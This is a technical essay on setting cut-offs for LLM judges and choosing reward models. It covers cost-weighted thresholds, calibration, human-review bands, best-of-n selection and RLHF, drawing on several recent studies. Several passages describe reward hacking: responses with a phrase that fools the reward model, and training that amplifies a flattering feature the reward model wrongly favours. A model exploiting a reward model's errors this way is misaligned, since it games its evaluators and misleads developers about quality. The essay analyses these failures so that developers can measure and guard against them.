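The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A false accept passes an output that should fail, and a false reject fails one that should pass. Let their costs be cFA and cFR, and let p be the probability that an output is good. Accepting the output has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cFA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × cFR. Accepting is at least as cheap when

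(1 − p) × cFA ≤ p × cFR,

which rearranges to

p ≥ cFA / (cFA + cFR).

If a false accept and a false reject are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a false accept is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. An output with an 80% chance of being good should then fail, because accepting it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

Agreement with reference labels doesn't distinguish false accepts from false rejects. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, a judge built on the model gpt-oss-20b agreed with the reference labels on 273 of 300 answers (91%). It made one false accept and 25 false rejects, and once confused an incorrect answer with a refusal to answer. The other judges made between 8 and 21 false accepts. If a false accept counts nine times as much as a false reject, gpt-oss-20b's false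 accepts and false rejects add up to a weighted total of 34, while each other judge's false accepts alone add up to at least 72. Even a judge with 8 false accepts and no other errors, which would agree with the labels on 97% of answers, would have a weighted total more than twice that of gpt-oss-20b.

Dear Algo, a feature of Meta's social network Threads, lets people type requests such as "more NBA news". In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that accepting an irrelevant post can lead to repeated unwanted posts, whereas rejecting a relevant one mainly leaves fewer posts to show. They therefore tested a strict gate that accepts only posts a judge labels "Relevant", not those it labels "Partial". In a blinded audit, people agreed that 94.4% of the accepted posts were relevant (95% confidence interval 88.8% to 98.9%).

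This is strong evidence for the strict gate but not for any other cut-off on the same judge's scores. Wang and colleagues themselves say that validation applies to a whole instrument, meaning the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and cut-off. Relevance was also partly a matter of opinion. Three people rated each of the 300 posts in the audit, and they were unanimous on only 118.

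### Calibration at the cut-off

The cost rule needs a probability, but a reward model's score isn't one. Developers can use labelled outputs to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. The curve is calibrated at 0.9 if 90% of the outputs given a probability of 0.9 are good. Being calibrated on average is much weaker, because it means only that the average probability matches the overall share of good outputs.

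Suppose a scorer gives half of all outputs a 0.95 probability of being good and the other half 0.55, but 80% of the first half and 70% of the second are good. The scores and the true shares both average 75%, so the scorer is calibrated on average. With a cut-off of 0.9, the software accepts the first half. The scores imply that 5% of those outputs are bad, but 20% are. If a false accept is nine times as harmful as a false reject, the software should have rejected every output.

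*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges used in occupational AI measurement, compared the judges' acceptance rate, the share of outputs rated 7 or higher, with the rate from reference ratings. With raw scores, the judges' rate was off by a median of 24 percentage points. Adding a constant to correct the judge's average removed almost all the error in the average rating, but the acceptance rate was still off by a median of 11 points and at worst by 35. Fitting an isotonic curve to the ratings didn't help much more.

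One likely reason is that predicted ratings vary less than actual ones. If a judge can't tell outputs apart, the best prediction for each is the average, perhaps 6.5. No predicted rating then reaches 7, though 45% of the actual ratings might. Predicting the chance that each output's rating is at least 7 avoids this problem, and when the researchers did so, the median error in the acceptance rate fell to zero.

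But a cut-off can produce the right acceptance rate and still pass the wrong outputs. A constant prediction made without the judge also had a median error of zero.

If a developer only wants to know a system's overall failure rate, it is possible to allow for the judge's mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small labelled set to estimate the share of bad outputs that a judge flags, T, and the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake, F. If a share α of all outputs are bad, the judge flags

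F + (T − F) × α

of them. With T at 90% and F at 5%, a system that fails 10% of the time gets 13.5% of its outputs flagged. A release test that allows a 10% failure rate should therefore compare the flagged share with 13.5%, and also allow for sampling error in all the estimates.

### A fixed cut-off on changing data

A well-calibrated cut-off can become wrong when the outputs change. Suppose good answers have normally distributed scores with a mean of 2, bad answers have a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If half the answers are good, the odds that an answer with score s is good are e^(2s−2) to 1. These odds reach nine to one at a score of 2.10, so this is the right cut-off if a false accept is nine times as bad as a false reject. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps this cut-off after the outputs change.

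| Answers | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Accepted answers that are bad | Chance that an answer at the cut-off is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half are good | 1.8% | 54% | 4% | 90% |
| One in ten is good | 1.8% | 54% | 26% | 50% |
| Half are good, all scores 0.5 higher | 5.5% | 34% | 8% | 77% |

The AUC is 92% in every row. In the second row, the scorer rates good and bad answers as before, but many more of the answers are bad, so more bad ones would pass. This could happen if users started asking harder questions. The cut-off would have to rise to 3.20 to follow the cost rule again, and the software would then reject 88% of the good answers. The shift in the third row might come from an update to the reward model, or from a new language model whose style it scores higher. Raising the cut-off by 0.5 would fully correct it.

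The first row also shows why a low error rate among accepted outputs doesn't prove that the cut-off is in the right place. Only 4% of the accepted answers are bad, but 10% of the answers at the cut-off are. Likewise, the 94.4% in the Threads audit is an average over all the accepted posts, and the most doubtful ones may be less often relevant.

### A judge that correlates at 0.92

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) measured pass-or-fail accuracy directly. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements. Because he chose which elements went into each answer, the reference labels had no annotation errors. He replaced many of the missing elements with distractors, which were sentences on the same subject with different content. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, answered yes or no for each element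 and returned ten readable verdicts for 180 of the answers.

On those 180, the correlation between the judge's totals and the true totals was 0.921. The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones, so its totals were too high by 0.46 on average. The correlation doesn't reflect this error, because adding a constant to every total leaves it unchanged. If a judge overcounted every answer by exactly one element, the correlation would be 1, but every answer one element short of the pass mark would pass.

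One answer about refrigerators, for example, contained five elements. The judge counted six, because it accepted a statement about an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. With a pass mark of six, the answer would wrongly pass.

The next table shows how often the judge's pass or fail was correct. The last two columns include the 30 answers whose verdicts the software couldn't read, because it still has to handle them.

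| Pass mark | 180 scored answers (95% interval) | All 210, unreadable verdicts treated as a fail | All 210, unreadable verdicts counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% (92.2–99.4) | 86.2% | 82.4% |
| 5 | 92.8% (89.3–96.2) | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| 6 | 90.0% (85.1–94.5) | 85.2% | 77.1% |
| 7 | 91.7% (85.6–97.3) | 88.1% | 78.6% |

At a pass mark of 6, an accuracy of 90% means 18 wrong decisions out of 180. Almost all of them must be false accepts, since the judge hardly ever rejected an element that was there. The average answer had 5.5 elements, so perhaps half of the 180 answers should have failed. If so, the judge passed about one in five of the answers that should have failed. That rate is much worse than the overall accuracy suggests, and about twice the judge's false-accept rate for single elements.

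Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those lines might reduce the errors considerably. The study used only one judge, and its task was probably easier than judging ordinary text because the same sentences appeared word for word in many answers. The intervals are wide because only 13 questions remained after the unreadable verdicts were removed.

### Reliability statistics that need no labels

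Zhu found that none of three statistics from educational testing measures whether the judge is right. These statistics are tempting because they don't need reference labels, which are expensive.

The first is KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937 to measure how consistently the items on a test rank people. For K elements it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²),

where p is the share of answers marked as containing an element, the sum runs over the elements, and s² is the variance of the totals. It is high when the elements tend to be present or absent together. Suppose a judge marks all ten elements as present in every long answer and as absent in every short one. Its KR-20 is 1, whatever the answers say.

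In Zhu's data, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. He then simulated a judge that was wrong on 4.72% of elements, the rate he had measured, and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

The dependability index takes a pass mark into account, which makes it look more relevant, but answers close to the pass mark can lower it even if the judge makes no mistakes. This is because the index is the average squared distance of the answers' underlying proportions of elements from the pass mark, divided by the average squared distance of their observed proportions from it.

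Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten elements as a sample from a much larger set. It estimates the probability that an answer's result on the ten matches the result it would get on the whole set. Ten elements are a small sample, so even a perfect scorer falls short of 100%. The table gives both statistics for Zhu's judge and for a perfect scorer.

| Pass mark | Dependability, judge | Dependability, no errors | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, no errors |
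|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

At pass marks of 4 and 5, the imperfect judge does better than the perfect scorer on both statistics. Livingston–Lewis accuracy would help a developer find out whether an answer would still pass with a different checklist. The developer needs reference labels to find out how often the judge is right.

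### Leaving doubtful cases to a person

Software doesn't have to decide every case. It can use two cut-offs, accept outputs above the higher one, reject those below the lower one, and send the rest to a person. If a review costs cR and the reviewer is always right, accepting is cheaper than a review when (1 − p) × cFA < cR, and rejecting is cheaper when p × cFR < cR. A person should therefore decide when

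cR/cFR < p < 1 − cR/cFA.

With penalties of 9 for a false accept, 1 for a false reject and 0.5 for a review, the review band runs from 0.5 to 0.94. If the review penalty is 0.9 or more, the band disappears and the single cut-off of 0.9 is best.

This again requires calibrated probabilities. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, instead set a limit on the error rate and choose the band from labelled data. Their judges decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. Let p be the probability that the judge gives to "True" rather than "False". Its uncertainty is the entropy

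U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5. The judge gives a verdict only if U is at most t. With natural logarithms, a t of 0.325 means that it abstains when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. (Landesberg found that small score margins were a poor guide to doubtful cases, but his judge's top scores nearly always tied.)

To choose t, the researchers run the judge on a calibration set of labelled answers. For each possible t, they count the verdicts it would give and the errors among them. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so they calculate an upper limit with a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The limit is the highest true error rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. With no errors in m verdicts, it is the rate R that solves

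(1 − R)^m = 0.05.

The limit falls below 10% after 29 verdicts without an error, and below 5% after 59. Of the values of t that keep the limit within the target, the largest leaves the fewest cases for a person to judge.

Badshah and colleagues also give the judge a second attempt when its uncertainty is too high. The software searches the web with the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again, with a separate limit on uncertainty. The judge abstains only if its uncertainty exceeds this second limit. The study excluded those cases from the results and did not have people review them.

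The guarantee holds for a pair of cut-offs chosen in advance. But the researchers search many pairs for the one that gives the most verdicts, and some pair may look safe by chance. To correct for this, they can divide the allowed 5% chance that the guarantee fails by the number of pairs. With 1,000 calibration answers, there can be up to a million pairs. For a million pairs, it would take 328 verdicts without an error, rather than 59, to support a 5% limit on the error rate.

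The table shows the share of cases in which the judge gives a verdict (coverage), before and after this correction. Qwen3-8B both wrote and judged the answers.

| Error target | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 10% | 63% → 1% | 87% → 0% | 4% → 0% | 2% → 0% |
| 15% | 91% → 64% | 100% → 93% | 49% → 0% | 24% → 0% |
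| 20% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 74% → 30% | 82% → 5% |

Without the correction, the average error rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed at or below the target in every setting. The correction is also stricter than necessary, because neighbouring limits select almost the same cases. The uncorrected limits seem reasonable in practice, but a developer who needs a formal guarantee must either accept the correction's lower coverage or set the limits in advance.

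Either way, a low error rate requires leaving many cases to people. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, a 20% error target leaves about 260 of every 1,000 cases to people, and about 18% of the judge's other 740 verdicts are wrong. A 10% target leaves about 960 to people. With search results, the judge was already right on 84% of TriviaQA answers and 88% of PopQA answers, so it could meet a 20% target without abstaining, and 100% coverage there doesn't show that abstaining works well.

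On HotpotQA with a 20% target, the second attempt raised coverage, the share of cases in which the judge gave a verdict, from 5% to 74%. Much of this gain seems to come from the new prompt, because coverage still reached 57% when that prompt contained no search results. Badshah and colleagues credit the search results, which seem to explain only part of the gain.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong, counting false accepts and false rejects together. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and a judge confidently calls all 1,000 correct. Its error rate is 10%, which meets a 15% target, but it has accepted all 100 wrong answers. A developer who is mainly worried about false accepts could apply the same method to the "True" verdicts alone.

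The limit is also an average over all the verdicts, so the error rate on one subject can be far higher. Errors are measured against the labels in the calibration set. In the main experiments, another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced those labels by comparing each answer with a list of accepted ones. When Badshah and colleagues instead required an exact match with a listed answer, a larger judge with a 15% target saw its coverage on Natural Questions fall from 56% to 0%. Exact matching marks many correct answers as wrong, which makes the judge appear to make more errors.

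The calibration answers must resemble those the judge will evaluate in use. Badshah and colleagues say that changing the task, judge or answering model requires a new calibration. Search results also change, so they repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later. Most of the top three pages were different, but the error rate stayed below the target with the old limits, and coverage changed by no more than six percentage points.

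## Selecting from many responses and training on the score

Software that keeps the highest-scoring of many responses also finds the ones that the reward model overrates most. Suppose one response in every 1,000 is bad but contains a phrase that makes the reward model score it above every good response, and the model orders all other pairs correctly. A random pair contains exactly one bad response with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.2%, so pairwise accuracy is about 99.8%. A test on 500 random pairs would have a 37% chance of finding no mistakes.

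Best-of-n picks a bad response whenever at least one of the n responses is bad, which happens with probability

1 − 0.999^n.

The table also gives the average quality of the pick if ordinary responses have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and bad ones have quality 0. This average is 0.999^n, the chance that no response is bad, times n/(n + 1), the expected quality of the best of n ordinary responses.

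| n | Chance of a bad pick | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Quality peaks at n = 31 responses. With 1,000, the software does worse than if it had shown the user a single random response. The bound for uniformly small errors does not rule this out, because the reward model's error on a bad response is as large as the whole quality scale.

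### A guarantee for the right n

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a small pairwise error is nevertheless enough for best-of-n to work well if the developer chooses n carefully. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen response is better than a random response from the same language model, with a tie counted as half a win. The pairwise error ε is the share of random pairs from that language model that the reward model misorders. (A pair counts as half a mistake if the scores tie and the qualities don't, or the reverse.)

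The theorem compares best-of-n with a target, which can be any way of answering the prompt that uses responses the language model could have written. One possible target always gives a response from the best 5%. It makes each of those responses 20 times as likely as the language model does. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, so it may not be able to match a very selective target. Let E_M be the part of the target's probability that lies beyond M times the language model's own:

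E_M = sum over responses of max(0, target probability − M × model probability).

For the best-5% target, E_M is zero once M reaches 20. For any M, the proof shows that the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the target's by at most

(M + n) × ε + E_M + ½ × e^(−n/M).

The first term is the loss caused by misordered pairs. Best-of-n chooses any given response at most n times as often as the language model writes it, so it encounters the reward model's mistakes at most n times as often as random sampling does. E_M is the part of the target that the draws cannot reproduce. The last term covers the chance that none of the n draws can serve as a sample from the target. Each draw can do so with probability 1/M, so this chance is at most e^(−n/M).

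Setting M to n / log(1/ε) gives the theorem as Sriraman and Block state it, where ≲ leaves out a constant factor:

shortfall ≲ n × ε × log(1/ε) + E_(n / log(1/ε)).

They also prove a lower bound on the shortfall of any method that can only draw responses and look at their scores. For any ε below ½, if the language model spreads its probability so finely that no single response has a noticeable share, there are cases in which the method's shortfall is at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M × ε + E_M. So with the right n, best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and no method can guarantee a much better win rate from the same samples and scores.

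In the opening example, ε is 0.002 and the best-5% target has a win rate of 97.5%. With n = 50 and M = 20, the shortfall is at most 70 × 0.002 + 0.04, or 0.18, which guarantees a win rate of at least 79%. The actual win rate is about 93%. With n = 1,000, the first term alone is 2.04. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. The actual win rate is only 37%.

Real reward models make far more mistakes than this. The ones that Razin and colleagues trained misordered 34% to 41% of pairs from the language model they were used with. At ε = 0.34, the bound exceeds 1 with only two responses. The theorem therefore gives no absolute guarantee for such a model, though it still implies that a cleverer selection rule would do little better in the worst case. It also doesn't specify which n to use. That depends on ε and on the target, so a developer has to try several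 values and measure the results.

Sriraman and Block propose a variant that still works when n is large. The software draws n responses and returns a random one from the n/M highest-scoring, instead of the top one. However large n is, this makes no response more than about M times as likely as it was before selection, and the shortfall is at most a constant times E_M + M × ε + 1/n. In the opening example, with n = 1,000 and M = 20, the software picks at random from the top 50 responses, about one of which is bad. The chance of a bad pick falls from 63% to 2%, and average quality is about 0.96, slightly above the best that plain best-of-n can do. The developer still has to tune M, drawing 1,000 responses takes a lot of computation, and the evidence for the variant is purely mathematical.

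### Why a good win rate can hide poor quality

A win rate measures how often the chosen response is better, not by how much. Suppose the bad response in the opening example is a command that deletes the user's files, and its quality is −1,000 instead of 0. The pairwise error and the win rates stay the same, but the average quality of a best-of-4 pick falls from 0.80 to −3.2, while a single random response would average −0.5. Best-of-4 is then the worse choice even though it wins about 80% of comparisons, because it quadruples the risk of picking the command that deletes the files.

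Sriraman and Block prove that no selection method can avoid this. In their construction, the reward model gives the same top score to a group of responses. Most of the group are valuable, but a small part, which the selection method favours, is worthless. Multiplying the value of the valuable responses by any number multiplies the expected loss by the same number and leaves the pairwise error unchanged.

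In the proof, quality can grow without limit, but rare successes cause a similar problem even on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose 1% of attempts at a hard problem succeed and have quality near 1, while the rest have quality near 0, with slight differences among them. The reward model ranks the best 1% of the failures above the successes but makes no other mistakes. It misorders only 0.02% of pairs, and this error can lower the win rate by at most about one percentage point. Yet best-of-100 returns a success only 24% of the time, compared with 63% for a perfect scorer.

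If every response is either right or wrong, win rate and average quality rise and fall together, so the theorem covers both. Huang and colleagues had already found in 2025 that best-of-n is optimal in this case with a suitable n. They also showed that it is suboptimal for average quality in general, even when the reward model's mean squared error is small. The two papers disagree less than their main claims suggest, because one measures win rate and the other measures average quality.

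### How well accuracy predicts the result

A developer wants to know whether the more accurate of two reward models will give better results. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this without human raters in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the reference that defined true quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it, which made 90 combinations.

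For each combination, they used the substitute to improve the Llama model's answers, either by best-of-n or by PPO training, and calculated

(quality with the substitute − starting quality) / (quality with the reference − starting quality).

A value of 1 means the substitute did as well as the reference. The table shows how this value correlated with the substitute's pairwise accuracy on the original RewardBench.

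| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.656 | 0.465 |

Accuracy is useful here, but reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different outcomes. Outcomes were harder to predict with PPO than with best-of-n. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because best-of-n is a more local and stable way of optimising.

They then changed the test pairs to see which ones predicted the outcome best. Taking the test responses from the language model they were going to optimise had no consistent effect, lowering the correlation for best-of-n from 0.753 to 0.644 but raising it for PPO from 0.610 to 0.648. The quality of the responses mattered more. The most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. PPO moves the language model further from its starting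 point, so the reward model ends up comparing better responses than the language model wrote at first.

The topic of the prompts also mattered, at least for best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. With PPO, the correlation for mathematics prompts was only 0.15, perhaps because training on all the topics at once lets one affect another.

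Testing each prompt with five responses instead of two raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Both gains are smaller than the reported uncertainty, about 0.04 to 0.05 for the two-response figures. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. Ranking five responses takes more work than comparing two. When Wen and colleagues held the number of simulated human comparisons fixed, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but did not noticeably help for PPO.

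Why would equal accuracy lead to unequal outcomes? Wen and colleagues begin with the simplest case, in which each score is the true quality plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, a standard result gives

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π.

When selection raises the score by some amount, the expected rise in quality is a fixed share of it (in the units of the score). That share is

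ρ² = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)).

About a fifth of the apparent gain is real at 65% accuracy, half at 75% and nine-tenths at 90%. In this model, that share depends only on accuracy, and drawing more responses always helps.

The experiments didn't always follow this pattern. Quality hardly fell as n grew when the reference was the reward model trained on unflipped labels. When the reference came from data with 15% of the labels flipped, quality eventually fell for nearly all the substitutes, including some about as accurate as substitutes that had done well before. A fall like that requires errors concentrated among the highest scores, as in the opening example, and such errors barely change average accuracy.

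### Training can go further than selection

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely. Training has no such limit, and it can turn a response that the language model gave once in 1,000 attempts into its usual answer. Suppose bad responses occur at that rate and always outscore the other responses to the same prompt. With four samples per prompt, any one prompt has only a 0.4% chance of producing a bad response, but 60,000 prompts produce about 240. If those responses share some feature, such as a flattering phrase, training makes that feature more common in the next round of samples.

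Developers limit this with a KL penalty on moving far from the original language model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, training that reaches its exact optimum gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score/λ).

Suppose all ordinary responses get the same score and the bad one, which starts with a probability of 0.1%, scores higher by 1. With λ = 0.5, its probability rises only to 0.7%. With λ = 0.1, it rises to 96%. If the bad response leads by 0.01 instead of 1, its probability stays at about 0.1% even with λ = 0.1. Best-of-n would choose the bad response with either lead, since the method uses only the order of the scores.

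So a reward model's mistake that ruins best-of-n can have little effect on training if the margin is small and the KL penalty is strong enough. Training can also make a wrongly favoured response far more common than best-of-n would at any realistic n. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margins, and Wen and colleagues ran PPO with no KL penalty, which may be another reason PPO was harder to predict.

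### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The formula describes the result of training to convergence, but training usually stops long before that. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still improve the policy so slowly that a less accurate reward model produces a better policy in the time available.

The mechanism is easiest to see with two responses. Let the language model give A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, where p = sigmoid(z) and training adjusts z. The average score is p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B). Its slope with respect to z, which determines how fast training moves, is

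p × (1 − p) × (r(A) − r(B)).

The variance of the scores is p × (1 − p) × (r(A) − r(B))². The variance and the slope are both small if the scores are close together or if one of the responses almost never occurs. With p = 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a slope of 0.2, while scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give a slope of 0.005. Training starts 40 times more slowly in the second case, though both reward models rank A above B.

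For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average quality by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where reward variance is the variance of the scores over the language model's own responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. A flat start would be harmless if the slope soon became steeper, but the proof shows that low variance also keeps the slope from growing quickly.

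A second theorem covers a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each response. For any starting point, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training produces it quickly. The inaccurate one can give a high score to one very good response and the same low score to everything else. It gets almost no pairs right because it ties responses that differ in quality. Training on its scores still quickly makes the good response more likely. A third theorem, for the same simplified model, shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the language model, because a reward model's scores hardly vary across the responses it is used on if it singles out one that the language model almost never gives.

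The theory assumes that training follows the exact slope in tiny steps, whereas real training estimates the slope from samples. Razin and colleagues therefore ran experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using the reward model ArmoRM to define true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between Pythia's own responses and comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

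| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own responses | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own responses | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

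Reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the training prompts with RLOO. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the language model's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Training on the squeezed model raised true quality much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised true quality faster than training on ArmoRM, the model that defined true quality.

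These correlations come from a handful of reward models, and the squeezed one was built to be accurate and slow. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the language model's own responses fall together from row to row, so their effects can't be separated by comparing those models. The case for variance as a separate cause rests mainly on the squeezed model, ArmoRM itself and the proofs.

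Faster training also doesn't guarantee a good final result. With longer training on the imperfect reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In an experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every language model also had the lowest RewardBench score. It produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true quality. Which of the four worked best depended on the language model.

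Small margins don't cause a comparable problem for best-of-n, because a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the n responses, even if that response scores only 0.001 higher than the next. GRPO should also be less affected by small margins, because it divides by the spread of the scores for each prompt, though this also enlarges false differences.

### Is moderate accuracy better?

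Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that language models learn best from reward models of moderate accuracy. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to give long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers stopped training these reward models at different points, which gave accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. For all three qualities, the best language model was trained with a reward model that was not the most accurate one.

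The evidence for this is weak. Chen and colleagues judged the results with three other reward models, whose accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%. These are hardly more accurate than the best ones under test, so a small difference between two language models could easily come from errors in the judging. The comparison also picks the best result from many reward models and many points in training. Since many of the reward models are moderately accurate and only one is the most accurate, a moderate one could come first by luck. And since accuracy depended on how long each reward model had trained, something else that changes during training may have caused the effect.

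Chen and colleagues suspect that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting. Another possible explanation, from Razin and colleagues' theory, is that a less accurate reward model may produce more varied scores. The best reward models for relevance and completeness gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones, but the best one for factuality gave less varied scores. The experiment used one dataset and small models, so it suggests only that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best for training, and doesn't give developers a reason to prefer a less accurate one.

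### Asking people about the results

The studies so far used reward models to judge whether the outcome was good. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human judgments instead. The study used each of nine popular, highly rated reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The training data were 8,000 prompts with 16 responses each. For every prompt, the reward model's highest-ranked response became the "chosen" one, and another from its ranking, picked at random, became the "rejected" one. Each copy was then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that uses a fixed set of preference pairs.

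Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared answers from the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days. The table shows each model's Arena score, calculated from these votes, and the reward model's accuracy at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
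| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 61% | 1172 |

The untrained Llama model scored 1178, and the 95% intervals extend about 10 points each way, so four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement. If the scores follow the usual Elo scale, the 44 points between the top and bottom rows mean people would prefer the top model over the bottom one about 56% of the time.

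The correlation between the two columns is 0.60, or 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. Accuracy on a separate set of about 16,000 human votes was the best single predictor of the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues report that their benchmark overall had a correlation of 0.77 with those scores, which rose to 0.80 when they emphasised the categories in which each reward model did worst. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

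Frick and colleagues used Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho to measure how well each reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots, which is a different task from ranking responses to one prompt. Both measures had almost no correlation with the Arena scores. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

With only nine points, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the correlation is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers compared many measures and topics. They also note that they tested only one language model and one training method. DPO learned from responses that the original model had already written, so it had little chance to amplify the reward models' rare errors. In the same paper's best-of-n tests on programming tasks, however, many reward models picked worse programs as the number of samples rose towards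 32.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement may come from which reward models the researchers compared. Wen and colleagues deliberately created large differences in accuracy by flipping labels, whereas Frick and colleagues chose nine models that had all done well on RewardBench. A correlation shrinks when the range of one variable is narrow. If accuracy and outcome have a correlation of r over a wide range, and the chosen models vary only u times as much in accuracy, the expected correlation is

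r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

With r = 0.75 and u = 0.25, this gives a correlation of 0.27. In a sample of nine models, the observed correlation could then easily be negative, even though accuracy matters just as much as before. The negative result for RewardBench is therefore good evidence that small differences between top scores are a poor basis for choosing, but it only weakly suggests that the scores are useless.

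Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results from both best-of-n selection and PPO training. The scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results, and the benchmark's task of finding the one correct response among four closely resembles best-of-n. The scores were much less predictive of PPO results, especially when the reward model came from a different checkpoint than the language model. Razin and colleagues' theory could explain this, since the same reward model can separate one language model's responses clearly and another's hardly at all. Nobody has shown that this explains the PPO results.

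The results also depend on when they are measured. After one pass through the training prompts, reward models differ mainly in how quickly the model trained on their scores improves, but after many passes the main difference is how far their highest-scoring responses are from being the best ones. A reward model with widely spread but unreliable scores can look excellent at the first check and poor at the last, so two correctly run studies can rank the same reward models differently.

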